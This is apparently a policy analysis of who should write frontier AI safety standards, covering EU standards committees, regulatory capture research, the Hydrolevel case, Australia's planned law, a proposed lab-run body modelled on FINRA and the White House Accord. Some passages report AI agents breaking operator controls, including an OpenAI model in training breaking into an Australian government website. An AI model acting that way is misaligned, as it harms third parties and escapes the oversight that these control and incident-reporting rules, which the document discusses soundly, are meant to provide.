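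A lab can inform a standard by supplying evidence, commenting on drafts or answering questions, but it at least partly decides the standard when it controls the wording, sets the pass mark or votes on the result. ARI wants the labs' perspective to inform federal rules but holds that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), ARI's detailed proposal, would have a regulator set the standards after drawing on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research.

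US agencies worked in roughly this way on the incident practices that NIST announced in October 2026 and issued jointly with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices are ten voluntary steps for cases in which an AI agent breaks its operator's controls without instruction. Members of a task group in NIST's consortium, which includes some of the labs, gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices are still fairly demanding, advising developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses when designing their controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

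A bill introduced in Congress the same month would give companies a larger role. It would create a roundtable, including AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, to develop voluntary standards for using AI in cyber defence. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, argues that the companies should work directly with the people who defend power grids and hospitals, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

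A regulator with few experts of its own may adopt most of a draft that a lab sends it, so in practice a lab that informs a standard may also decide much of it. Keeping the two roles separate requires a regulator that can judge and rewrite drafts itself, which is an argument for hiring experts, as AISI has done.

### Whether companies adopt what they helped to write

AISI has chosen a voluntary route, and a voluntary standard achieves little if the labs ignore it. Mueller and Yoo argue that companies that contribute meaningfully to a standard are more likely to accept it and to go beyond box-checking when they apply it. RAND, a US research organisation, also lists stakeholder engagement among the principles that support the legitimacy and adoption of security rules for AI. An engineer who argued for a test will plausibly run it more conscientiously than one who had no part in choosing it.

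How much this matters depends on what the standard costs. Mueller and Yoo note that companies have strong reasons to adopt standards that make products work together. They are less confident about standards that impose costs without an immediate benefit, such as those meant to reduce bias. Many safety standards are of this kind. Mueller and Yoo argue that companies will adopt demanding standards anyway because they fear stricter regulation, lawsuits or public anger. That may well be right, but then companies would be adopting the standards largely because of outside pressure, which would also push them towards a standard that somebody else had written.

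Companies may also adopt a standard readily because they made it easy to meet, so one cannot tell from a high adoption rate whether they accepted demanding requirements or removed them. Where the law attaches a benefit to a standard, as EU law does through the presumption of conformity, a company has a reason to follow it even if the working group rejected all of its proposals.

### Whether outsiders are too slow

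Mueller and Yoo say regulators fall behind because their procedures take years and they hear about new technology late. The EU's first draft of the AI Act assumed that each system would have a particular use, and legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. The final Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. In early 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched advanced Western models with much less computing power, though analysts dispute the reported cost. Some newer techniques also improve a model by having it do more computing when it answers, which the training threshold does not count.

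These examples show that rules written into law can become outdated, but they are weaker evidence that the labs must help write the rules. OpenAI had released several versions of GPT before ChatGPT, so the EU's drafters could have learned about general-purpose models from public sources. Mueller and Yoo say companies are unlikely to be surprised by their own advances, but they can still be surprised by a rival's, such as DeepSeek's model.

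Involving industry experts does not make a formal standard quick to produce either. EN 18286 appeared more than two years after the AI Office signalled the need for it. Much of the delay comes from consultations and ballots, which exist so that other people can object. Mueller and Yoo accept that standards bodies recreate many of the delays of government to keep their legitimacy, and that adding participants slows them further. The American agencies, by contrast, published their incident practices in October after a NIST workshop in May. They could move quickly because the document is not binding and companies did not have to approve it.

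Writing standards too early also carries a risk. In the 1980s ISO, with the support of many governments, designed a complete set of rules for computer networks in advance, but they were too complicated to be practical. Networks instead adopted protocols from the IETF, which judged proposals by whether they already worked. Mueller and Yoo take this as a warning against standardising methods that nobody has tried, though they recognise that waiting for proven methods may expose the public to harm.

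AISI's plan to begin with best practice follows the same logic, since developers can try a method and revise it before a committee settles the wording of a standard. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises a recent voluntary agreement between the White House and leading labs for similar flexibility, but questions how long such rules can last. Until a best practice becomes a formal standard, a contract term or a legal duty, a lab that finds it too costly can stop following it.

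## The case against letting the labs write rules for themselves

Most critics of the labs' role in standards accept that drafters need some of the labs' knowledge. But a lab saves money if a standard is weak, or if meeting it costs rivals more than it costs the lab. It can also send people to committees that few of its critics can afford to attend, and outsiders rarely see what those people do there. Critics add that some of the questions a standard settles, such as how much discrimination to tolerate, are political, and that a private committee has no authority to answer them.

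### What the labs could gain

Critics often call the danger regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By that definition, persuading a committee to drop a useless test would not count as capture. The definition also assumes that people can agree on the public interest, which is difficult in AI, where the experts in the study named 14 different goals for regulation.

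Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mainly with people in the United States, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of capture predicts that established companies will ask for strict rules to keep out newcomers. Most interviewees were more worried about weak rules or no rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost billions of dollars.

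The two worries are compatible, because the same standard can be easy for a large lab to meet and expensive for a smaller rival. A former congressional staffer told the researchers that a large company may want the law to require what it already does. The company then avoids spending more on compliance, while its competitors have to reach the same level.

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The study is best read as a record of what well-informed outsiders feared in early 2024, before JTC 21 had published any standard for the AI Act and before Appia existed.

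Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in a later paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They list 27 mechanisms of capture and say that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency. Two of the mechanisms concern standards. In one, a consortium dictates practices without involving other affected groups, and in the other, a dominant company does so alone. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms in 100 news articles. Neither of the two about standards was among the ten most common, but newspapers seldom report on standards committees, so this is weak evidence that they are rare.

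The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. A quarter came from a collection that experts had chosen for being about capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of these, but in only 3% of the articles from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Two people labelled each article separately, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, and their list of mechanisms is more useful as a guide to what to look for.

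### Who can attend, and who can see them

According to *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025), most of the participation comes from large multinationals because few others can pay for years of committee work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that some who could take part in JTC 21 don't know they can. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified JTC 21 members for *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) and classed more than half of them as representing companies or consultancies.

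A multinational can also join several countries' national committees at once, which makes it easier to win over enough of them to block or pass a standard.

Consultants make it harder to see whose interests are being represented. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that seemingly separate experts in JTC 21 would back the same point, and later turned out to be all working for the same large technology companies. These accounts are anonymous, and the group that published them has a firm view on the matter. But outsiders have little means of checking them, because JTC 21's working documents are confidential.

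### How a company can shape a standard

Labs can first influence a standard when a committee decides what it will cover. Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, more than any other form of influence. One of them, an AI ethics researcher, complained that attention to generated text and images meant military, police and surveillance uses were ignored. Scope can matter just as much within a standard. A standard that applied only to released models, for example, would not cover a more capable model that a company was using internally.

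Drafting is the next opportunity to shape a standard, and it becomes more valuable when fewer people take part. When its AI standards were running late, CEN-CENELEC shortened the procedure for some of them, including drafts on datasets and bias. According to the law firm CMS, critics objected that a smaller drafting group would weaken consensus, while supporters pointed out that the public enquiry would still take place. However, commenters at the enquiry have to argue against a complete text.

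A drafter can also replace a required result with a required process. Suppose a draft requires a model to refuse at least 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests. Someone might reasonably argue that the right percentage is unknown, and propose that the provider instead "establish and document a procedure for evaluating refusals". The new clause still looks like a safety requirement, but a model that refuses only half of the requests could now pass. Another way to weaken a requirement is to make it optional, which Birhane and colleagues say happened to the human-rights protections in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

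Definitions and thresholds can have a similar effect. An expert at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced. A higher threshold would have applied the same duties to fewer models. The choice of metric matters too. According to the AI ethics researcher, companies often treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI, although it captures very little of the harm.

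Companies also control much of the evidence. Experts raised this in nine of the interviews, and one gave the example of OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. If a lab tells a committee that a proposed test would take six months, the other members may have no data to dispute this. The former congressional staffer compared the situation to arguing with the military about its own statistics, where "it feels like you're just losing". Keeping the discussion technical can also shut out groups that care about the outcome but can't follow the details.

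A company that dislikes one committee can put its effort into another. Corporate Europe Observatory says large technology companies promote ISO/IEC standards that often conflict with the AI Act. The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI has been writing standards since 2018, and JTC 21 can adopt them directly as European standards. This approach does not always succeed. For example, JTC 21 developed EN 18286 instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001.

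Finally, a company can influence how people interpret a standard after it's published. The best evidence for this comes from a US court case about boilers.

### The Hydrolevel case

A heating boiler can explode if its water runs too low. A low-water fuel cutoff prevents this by shutting off the fuel. For decades McDonnell & Miller dominated the US market for these devices. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel entered the market with a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, from McDonnell & Miller.

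The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a boiler code that 46 states adopted. It required a cutoff to stop the fuel when the water fell to the lowest visible part of a gauge. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this rule. After Hydrolevel won the contract, he and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get the answer no.

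The letter went out under the name of another McDonnell & Miller executive. An ASME employee forwarded it to Hardin, as was routine, so Hardin was answering a question he had helped to write. He treated his answer as "unofficial", which meant he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. He wrote that a time delay would leave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. The employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME's stationery.

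The reasoning was wrong because, as an appeals court later pointed out, the device could be installed high enough to allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it also confirmed the intent of its first letter and added a warning that James had suggested. Hydrolevel still had trouble selling its device. ASME later investigated, failed to discover what James had done, and concluded that its officials had acted properly. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold all its assets, except the right to sue, for salvage value.

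In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for what the volunteers did, even though they had acted to benefit an employer rather than ASME. People relied on the letter because it appeared to come from ASME, and the court thought ASME was best placed to prevent misuse of its reputation. If ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have had a reason not to find out what its volunteers were doing.

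Neither balanced membership in the drafting group nor a stricter ballot would have stopped James, because he did not need to change the code or win a vote. A rule against answering questions about a competitor's product might have. AI standards will also need a lot of interpretation, and the people with the time and knowledge to interpret them will often work for the companies that have to comply.

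However, the comparison is limited. McDonnell & Miller used an overly strict reading to hurt a rival, which could sue because it had lost sales. In AI, the more common fear is a lenient reading that suits every large developer. Such a reading might not injure any competitor, and members of the public it put at risk would find it much harder to bring an antitrust case.

### Who has the authority to decide

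European standards have mostly dealt with matters such as machine safety or the chemicals in toys. Corporate Europe Observatory says the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to implement rules on fundamental rights, transparency and fairness. *New study on the role of standards in EU digital policy legislation* (2023), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, reports that civil society representatives are seriously concerned because the standards bodies lack the institutions and procedures to handle questions about rights.

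This argument would hold even if the labs behaved perfectly. If university professors replaced every company employee on JTC 21, the committee would still choose how much a recruitment tool's error rates may differ between men and women, and a woman the tool rejected could not vote the professors out. Paying for charities to attend would make the committee better informed and more balanced, but would not give it a mandate from the public.

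The Commission arguably supplies the authority for harmonised standards, since it requests each one, takes part in some of the discussions and decides whether to cite the result. This is a real safeguard, but the Commission receives a finished text, often late, that it cannot simply rewrite. If it refuses to cite the text, companies are left without a standard. Legislators also routinely delegate technical questions, such as where to place a gauge, but it is difficult to decide which questions are technical.

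Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, have proposed dividing standards between two procedures. According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, they would keep the existing procedure for making products compatible and for setting minimum levels of health and safety protection, which they think it does well. Where a product affects many groups in different settings, the European Commission would itself preside over the drafting of common specifications. This would include cases where the interests of the people affected conflict directly with the provider's, or where protecting those people is politically controversial. Yeung and Shaw want this second procedure to be open to public participation, which they say the present one lacks.

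The proposal leaves unclear which procedure would apply to a frontier model. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons is about safety, which suggests the existing procedure. But it is politically controversial how much of that danger the public should accept and who should bear the cost of reducing it. Yeung and Shaw call for further work on the criteria. Without clearer criteria, companies could argue about which procedure applies, and the choice of forum would again become a way to influence the result.

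### What the AI Act allows

The AI Act already lets the Commission write common specifications for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* summary, it may do so if harmonised standards are unavailable or late, deal inadequately with fundamental rights, or do not comply with the Commission's request. It must consult an advisory forum. The legal text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires that the Commission has not already cited a harmonised standard covering the same requirements and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

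The Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, which presumably closed off this option for the quality management requirements the standard covers. If the Commission thinks another standard protects people's rights poorly, it should say so before citing that standard. The option seems more open for general-purpose models, for which companies rely on the code of practice.

Yeung called the missed deadline for the standards on high-risk systems an opportunity for the Commission to step in. But MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that officials told EU lawmakers they were not considering common specifications. The EU instead postponed the companies' duties.

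Other groups disagree about whether common specifications should be used more. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, recommends them where harmonised standards fail to address concerns about safety and fundamental rights. It also proposes a benchmarking institute and a central hub to support civil society in standards work. *Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023), from the US think tank ITIF, objects that common specifications could become powerful tools for protectionism. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) worries in *Common Specifications* that extending them to more laws before the EU reforms its standards system would create fragmentation and uncertainty. It also notes that nobody has resolved who holds the copyright when the specifications draw on existing standards.

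The Swedish concerns are practical, and the EU could address them. Protectionism is a more serious risk, because a Commission with the power to overrule industry for the public's benefit can also use that power to protect European companies.

### Australia's plan

Australia intends to put its requirements for frontier labs into law. In 2025, the government dropped plans for a dedicated AI act and relied on existing laws and voluntary standards. But in July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that a new Office of AI in his department would draft national standards. He expected to introduce the legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*. These "Australian AI Standards" would be legislation, unlike the documents ISO or CEN-CENELEC publish.

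The plan then became more urgent because of an incident in June, when an OpenAI model in training broke into a government website with health statistics. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

On 10 November the government announced what the law would require of frontier AI companies operating in Australia. They would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks and report incidents rapidly. They would also have to let independent evaluators test their models, and respond when the rules change. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman,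 points out that the government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a reportable incident, or said how large the penalties would be.

The plan answers the argument about authority, since ministers would propose the rules and parliament would vote on them. But labs would still have ways to influence the rules. A lab would want to shape the definitions and thresholds that the government has left open, and companies will be able to comment on them during the consultation.

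### Whether governments would do better

Defenders of private standards can say that critics compare a flawed committee with an ideal government. Like Mueller and Yoo, Moritz von Knebel notes in a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila that companies can outbid regulators for specialists. The Australian Computer Society raised a similar problem with Albanese's plan. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, its chief executive asked of the professionals who would test models and investigate incidents, "Where are those people in the plan?" The government says its AI Safety Institute will carry out the assessments.

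Governments also face heavy lobbying. In 2023, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. One of their interviewees said that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. If Birhane and colleagues are right, the protections in the EU's code of practice became weaker at each stage, even though no standards body controlled the text. That would make the code an awkward example for anyone who wants the Commission to take over the drafting.

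Critics can fairly reply that an outsider has a better chance of discovering and contesting lobbying of a minister than pressure on a working group. Researchers can produce those percentages because lobbyists and officials have to register some of their activities, whereas no comparable public record exists for JTC 21. Voters can also remove a government that gives in to the labs. Neither safeguard is sufficient, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would do much to curb industry influence.

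The lack of expertise is harder to answer. Von Knebel considers the usual remedies only partial. Secondments, for instance, build knowledge but can create a revolving door between regulators and industry. He also argues that public accountability suffers if private companies become the only judges of what regulators need to know. Leaving the work to a private standards committee would not solve the problem, because a government that cannot assess the labs' advice cannot supervise the committee either.

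A government may borrow the content of its rules from elsewhere until it has enough experts. The Australian ministers said their regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute "as global standards evolve", according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. If those global standards come from ISO/IEC or a consortium such as Appia, the labs could help write part of what Australia enforces without lobbying its parliament.

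## The plan for an industry-run standards authority

While Australia prepares to legislate, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body in the United States, without government oversight. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs to set and enforce rules for its members. The labs are modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. However, FINRA can discipline a firm largely because it has the backing of Congress and a federal agency.

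### How the plan came about

On 14 July 2026 Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that he wanted something like FINRA instead of a new federal agency. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), he thought it could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, with US backing.

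The White House considered a partnership of this kind and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes it to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Both explanations may be right, since *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg also advised President Trump against an industry standards body. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

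On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down and promising outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems. Hassabis endorsed the essay and pointed readers back to his July proposal. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

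Most of what is publicly known about SAFA comes from that article, which relies on unnamed sources, and from other outlets' summaries of it. OpenAI has confirmed the talks but not the details. As of early December, none of the three companies is known to have announced a launch, so SAFA is still a plan.

The labs' earlier interest in a federal version is some evidence that they are not creating SAFA mainly to escape oversight. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has also called on the government to set formal safety standards and establish a regulator. But the labs would probably have had a large part in writing the federal version's rules too, and government backing would have made them harder for competitors to ignore.

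### What SAFA would do

According to 李's summary, SAFA would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out what labs must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- certifying the people and organisations that audit labs.

Writing down what the labs' existing promises require may be the most useful part of the plan. Two labs can make the same promise and mean different things by it. If three labs agreed on what "testing before release" requires, outsiders could compare them, and a lab that wanted to do less would have to persuade the other two or openly depart from the agreement.

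Auditors need to be certified so that a lab can't hire an unqualified one that will approve anything. But if the labs control the body that issues the certificates, an auditor that is hard on them may worry about getting its certificate renewed.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some testing, but some members think it lacks the resources to keep up with new models and want to supplement its tests. If SAFA did the testing, it could write and run a test while depending on money from the company that had to pass it.

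It is also unclear who would have to meet SAFA's standards. SAFA would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation, but its membership rules are still undecided. The planners do not expect the first round to cover Meta or many developers of open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The standards could cover these developers later if their models became capable enough. Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are also undefined.

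The planners have discussed several candidates for senior posts. The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive. Other candidates include Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. 李 cautions that the planners had not formally approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano would bring expertise in testing, but Christiano's board seat would raise a question about his independence from OpenAI, one of the founders.

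### How FINRA works

FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It is a private non-profit organisation with more than 3,000 member firms. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 now requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to a registered securities association, which in practice means FINRA, so a firm that objects to its rules can't simply leave and carry on trading.

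FINRA's by-laws require its board to have more public governors, who have no significant business ties to the industry, than industry governors. Small, medium-sized and large firms each elect some of the industry governors, so the biggest firms do not fill all of those seats. FINRA receives no tax money and is funded mainly by member fees, which vary with a firm's revenue, staff and trading.

FINRA writes its own rules but must submit them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises US securities markets. For most important changes, the SEC publishes the proposal, invites comments, and approves it only if it is consistent with the 1934 Act. The SEC can also amend or delete a FINRA rule on its own initiative. US law has a similar arrangement for the electricity grid, where a federal commission approves an industry body's reliability standards.

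FINRA's staff inspect firms and can demand documents and testimony. A panel can fine, suspend or expel a firm. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay its customers about $12.6 million, partly because it had given them false or misleading information. A firm that loses a case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

FINRA depends on the state even to collect its fines. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue a former member for an unpaid fine. Firms usually pay anyway, because those that refuse can lose their membership and with it the right to do business. The state also limits what FINRA can do. In 2024 another appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought a private body probably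 could not put a company out of business on its own.

### What SAFA could copy

| Feature | FINRA | SAFA, as reported | Could SAFA have this without the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Rules undecided | Only if labs agree to join |
| Approval of rules | SEC approves most rules and can change them | No government oversight | No, though it could invite public comment |
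| Board | More public than industry governors | Not known | Yes |
| Funding | Fees from thousands of firms | Not known | Yes, but from far fewer companies |
| Access to records | Members must hand over documents | Not known | By contract |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Not set out | Fines by contract, and expulsion from SAFA only |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not known | To a private panel, or to a court over breach of contract |
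| Antitrust protection | Courts have exempted some conduct that the SEC supervises | None known | No |

SAFA could copy much of FINRA's internal organisation. It could give outsiders most of the seats on its board, publish drafts, and let an independent panel hear appeals. Its members could sign contracts that let SAFA inspect their records and fine them. But a lab that SAFA expelled could still train and sell models, unless the lab's customers or a government acted on the expulsion.

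No single brokerage firm provides most of FINRA's income, but if three labs shared SAFA's costs equally, expelling one would cost SAFA a third of its budget. A lab that threatened to leave would therefore have a lot of influence over how SAFA treated it. The founders could reduce this problem by paying several years of nonrefundable fees into a fund in advance.

Even under government supervision, FINRA's predecessor, NASD, was not always independent of the dealers it regulated. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on NASD's Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted prices for many leading stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, which benefited dealers at investors' expense. The SEC investigated and concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers properly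 and that they had too much influence over it. NASD had to reform itself and agreed to spend $100 million on better supervision.

The professors could find this pattern because they had data on the quotes. Nobody outside a frontier lab has comparable data on how it tests its models. If SAFA wants outsiders to catch its mistakes, it will have to publish test results and incident reports that are detailed enough for them to check. The state also mattered in the Nasdaq case because, once the professors raised the alarm, the SEC could investigate and force NASD to change.

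### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report on SAFA, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new law. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces its four commitments. Each company promises to:

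1. run strong internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and fix any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

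The companies also commit to meeting regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". SAFA could host this work, but no known document gives it that role. The two groups' members also differ, since Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Accord but are not among SAFA's reported founders.

Zuckerberg praised the Accord as a significant positive step, although he had opposed a common standards body. The two positions are fairly consistent. Meta wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products, ETV Bharat reports, and the Accord starts from much the same idea. Under the Accord, each company has its own controls, auditor and board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets no common testing method and names no common auditor.

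SAFA could supply some of what the Accord leaves out by setting common testing standards and deciding who is qualified to audit. Some people would object to this. The Cato Institute likes the Accord partly because it lets labs choose auditors who don't need a government licence. A SAFA certificate would be a kind of private licence, and labs might find it hard to hire auditors who lack one.

Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee should aim to have met to review compliance.

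These dates would make the Accord more concrete, but a company could meet them all and still have weak controls. An auditor hired on the last permitted day could start work a month before the minimum standards are due. Unless the six companies agree on those standards together, each could have its own auditor checking it against a different set of requirements that the company wrote itself.

### Speed, and the lack of a federal regulator

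SAFA's supporters can argue that it could begin work long before any federal regulator exists. Its founders hope to go from a public proposal to a working organisation in well under a year. They need not wait for Congress, which had made little progress on AI before the November midterm elections. Three companies can also agree on a format for incident reports more quickly than dozens of national standards bodies, though partly because they leave out people who might raise useful objections.

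ETV Bharat reports that people in the industry doubt whether CAISI has the funds or the expertise to examine the newest models, and the labs have both. But Congress could direct the labs' money to a public evaluator instead, by charging developers of frontier models a compulsory fee and giving it to CAISI. CAISI would then not depend on any one lab's willingness to pay.

A private body might also give later legislators something to build on. The Accord acknowledges that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". US securities regulation offers a precedent. In the 1930s investment bankers wrote a code of conduct under a federal recovery programme, and when the Supreme Court struck that programme down, they kept a voluntary association going. In 1938 Congress allowed such associations to register with the SEC, and NASD registered the following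 year. Congress did not make membership compulsory for nearly all firms until 1983.

The example supports the idea that voluntary rules can grow into binding ones, but the SEC, which had existed since 1934, supervised NASD from the start. SAFA would begin without an equivalent regulator, and legislators might feel less need to create one if SAFA appeared to have the problem under control. 李 reports a related point from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded earlier. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up another organisation, which may not solve the problem.

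### What happens to a lab that refuses

A lab can stay out of SAFA, and a member can quit when a standard becomes expensive. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI, according to Stan. Basu (2026) summed up the White House's terms for the Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

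Defenders can reply that a voluntary body may still have some influence over its members, because customers and insurers could insist on its tests. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also has the power to act against companies that deceive consumers. The Cato Institute notes that the FTC might be able to punish labs that break their promises in the Accord, and a lab that falsely claimed to meet SAFA's standards would take a similar risk.

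This kind of enforcement works best when the promise is specific. It would be fairly easy to show that a company had not hired an auditor, but much harder to show that its controls were not "robust", a word the Accord does not define. The Cato Institute asks which agency would decide, whether a good audit would protect a lab from legal action, and whether penalties could go beyond fines to measures such as export controls. It worries that the lack of clear answers gives the executive too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes. A detailed SAFA standard could help by giving the FTC and the labs a definite text to argue from.

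None of this binds a lab that makes no promise. FINRA avoids the problem because a firm that refuses to join can't legally do most kinds of brokerage business. For SAFA to have the same power over a lab such as Meta, Congress would have to require membership, or at least require developers to meet an approved standard.

### Smaller companies and open models

SAFA's standards could also make it harder for new companies to compete. Some people in the industry fear this will happen, particularly to developers of open models, who may have little chance to help write the standards. An outside audit also costs a small developer a larger share of its revenue. A hypothetical $2 million test would be trivial for Google but might take up a large part of a start-up's annual budget.

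Some requirements would suit closed models much better than open ones, regardless of the cost of compliance. Suppose a standard required developers to cut off a user who was trying to build a weapon. OpenAI can do this because its customers reach its models through its own servers, but the developer of an open model can't, because people run copies on their own machines. Such a rule would help the founders against open competitors even if they sincerely believed it was necessary for safety.

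SAFA's planners can answer that they mean to cover only the most capable models, so most small companies would have nothing to do. That is reasonable for now, but a small company whose model later crossed the threshold would have to meet rules it had no part in writing. The Cato Institute raises the same objection to the Accord, because smaller developers had no say in its terms and may eventually have to follow them.

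If SAFA left out open models altogether, one that could help someone attack a power grid would be just as dangerous. Closed labs could also fairly complain about paying for tests that their competitors avoided. SAFA could instead require the same result of every model and let developers choose how to reach it. It could charge fees in proportion to revenue and reserve some board seats for small and open developers. FINRA similarly varies its fees and lets small firms elect governors.

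### Antitrust law

SAFA's founders compete with one another, and US antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually tolerate joint standards when the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. But under the Hydrolevel ruling, a standards body can be liable for its volunteers' misconduct even when it gains nothing from it.

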